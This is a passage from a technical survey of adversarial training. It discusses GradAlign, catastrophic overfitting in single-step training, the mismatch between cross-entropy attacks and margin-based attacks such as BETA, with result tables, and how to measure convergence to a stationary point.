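The most direct remedy is to keep the loss nearly linear within the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, does this by adding a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. Computing the penalty's gradient requires differentiating through the input gradient, which made training about three times slower than FGSM training alone. With the penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at radii up to 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 epochs, and clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training. Robustness still fell slightly in runs longer than 30 epochs, so some robust overfitting remained.

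This intervention is better evidence for the mechanism than the timing of the drop in alignment. But the penalty also changes the objective that training minimises, so the gain in robustness may not come entirely from a more accurate attack.

Other remedies aim to give the single step a better starting point. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* points out that two-step PGD is the same as FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation. Taking more steps raises the radius at which training collapses but does not rule collapse out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse at larger radii, and GradAlign prevented that collapse as well.

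Results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, only partly match those on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with random starts collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that the 6/255 result contradicts their other findings, and they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

Stopping training early preserves some robustness. Wong and colleagues check accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stop when it drops. The check takes little compute and detects the collapse in robustness directly, but the network stopped early had clean accuracy 14 points lower than the one trained to the end.

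### The price of a less accurate attack

When training does not collapse, extra attack steps help more at larger ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, all methods did almost equally well at radii up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. At 8/255, one-step training with random starts was about five points behind ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, with early stopping, it reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Steps beyond the tenth seem to matter little at the usual radius, since Wang and colleagues found similar robustness for training attacks of 10 to 40 steps in their work on FOSC.

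Given the theory, these differences are surprisingly small. If the FGSM loss before a collapse is 1.5 and the PGD loss is 5% higher, the value gap τ is at least 0.075. With ℓ = 10, the floor 4ℓτ on the average squared envelope gradient is then at least 3, which is too high for the bound to be useful. Yet the network was already fairly robust in that phase. The bound covers the worst way an attack can miss the maximum, but early in training the FGSM perturbation seems to give good enough weight gradients.

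After the collapse, the attack's error systematically works against training, because the weights influence which perturbation the attack finds, and gradient descent finds weights that make that perturbation harmless. An average gap measured at one moment is therefore weak evidence of whether training is about to exploit the attack.

### An accurate attack on the wrong loss

The attack can also be exact and still train the network on the wrong inputs, because maximising cross-entropy need not produce a misclassification. Cevher's four-class example compared two lists of probabilities. Robey and colleagues work out a case with an actual classifier. It has two inputs and three classes with scores

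```
class 1:  −x₂        class 2:  −x₁        class 3:  x₁
```

The clean input (0, −1) has scores (1, 0, 0), and the correct class is the first. The perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximise cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | class 1, correct |
| maximise the margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.920 | class 3, wrong |

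Cross-entropy rises when the correct class loses probability, no matter which classes gain it. The first perturbation lowers the correct class's score as far as possible and leaves the two wrong classes tied just below it. The second lowers the correct class's score less but raises one wrong class above it. The second attack is worse by the value gap in the convergence theorems, with τ = 0.05, but only the second finds the adversarial example.

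The conflict occurs only within a range of losses. If the worst cross-entropy is below log 2, no perturbation can flip the label. If it is above log K for K classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so another class must have a higher one and the label has flipped. A cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an adversarial example only when the maximum loss is between log 2 and log K, or between 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes. Attacks on networks trained with clean images usually push the loss above this range easily. Adversarial training lowers the attacked losses a great deal, which moves images into the range.

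#### The margin attack

Robey and colleagues call their alternative BETA, for best targeted attack. For each wrong class j, it finds the perturbation that maximises the margin, which is the score of class j minus the score of the correct class. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. They prove that this perturbation gives an adversarial example if its margin is positive, and that none exists otherwise. Training then updates the weights using the gradient of cross-entropy at that perturbation. Cross-entropy is a sensible loss to minimise because it is an upper bound on the classification error, up to a constant factor.

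The proof assumes that the attack finds the global maximum of each margin. For a deep network, the margin is no more concave than cross-entropy, so BETA removes the mismatch between the objectives but doesn't reduce the problem of local maxima.

The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with attack steps of 2/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and at the end of training. APGD is a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

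| Training | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 44.02 | 43.22 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

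The robust accuracy of BETA-trained networks hardly declines between the best and the last checkpoint, which is why Robey and colleagues blame the mismatch for robust overfitting. At the best checkpoint, however, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD training reach nearly the same accuracy under APGD, 44.32% and 44.36%. At the last checkpoint, BETA leads by 5.5 points under PGD-10 but by only 1.5 under APGD. The PGD-trained network's results at that checkpoint are also odd, because its accuracy is higher under APGD than under PGD-10, although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. It is therefore uncertain how much overfitting BETA removes.

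BETA also needs more computation. It runs nine attacks per image with ten classes and would run 999 with a thousand. The natural control for this would be an ordinary cross-entropy attack with nine restarts, but the comparison doesn't include one. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the paper as a chapter, claims "competitive empirical robustness" for BETA training, which is a fair description.

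The evidence for BETA as a test attack is stronger. On nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 defences, BETA with 30 steps left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. An attack within AutoAttack that also targets one wrong class at a time did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps. The benefit therefore seems to come from targeting each class, which is fast enough to do once at the end of training but slow to do at every update.

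### Attacks on word embeddings

Text is discrete, so gradient attacks on language models usually perturb word embeddings. More steps bring the attack closer to the worst perturbation of the embeddings, but that perturbation may not correspond to any text. An attacker who rewrites a sentence can also move its embeddings far outside the radius used in training. So even reaching τ = 0 in embedding space would not show how robust the model is to changes in real text.

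Zuo and colleagues measured translation quality rather than robustness, so their results do not show how many attack steps are needed. Isolating the effect of attack accuracy would require fixing the radius, varying only the number of steps, and testing every model against both a much longer embedding attack and attacks on the text itself.

### Stationarity

Nearly all of these experiments record accuracy or loss under some attack, and neither measures how close the weights are to a stationary point of φ. For example, in the training curves of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 inputs dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate. This suggests that the weights had been bouncing around at a distance set by the step size, as the weight does in the |θ| example, so a flat stretch of the curve does not show that the weights have reached a stationary point.

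Liu and colleagues tracked the weight gradients at attacked inputs, but these can stay large at a minimum of φ that lies on a kink. Fiez and colleagues measured the gradient of g on saved MNIST networks, but that gradient can vanish at weights where φ is high.

The gradient of the Moreau envelope would be the right quantity to measure. One could estimate its length by continuing to train from a checkpoint θ, using strong attacks, on the loss φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ), whose second term pulls the weights w back towards θ. Once this run settles, the distance between w and θ, divided by λ, estimates the length. None of the experiments above reports this estimate. It would also depend on the strength of the attack, because it would not account for perturbations that the attack misses.
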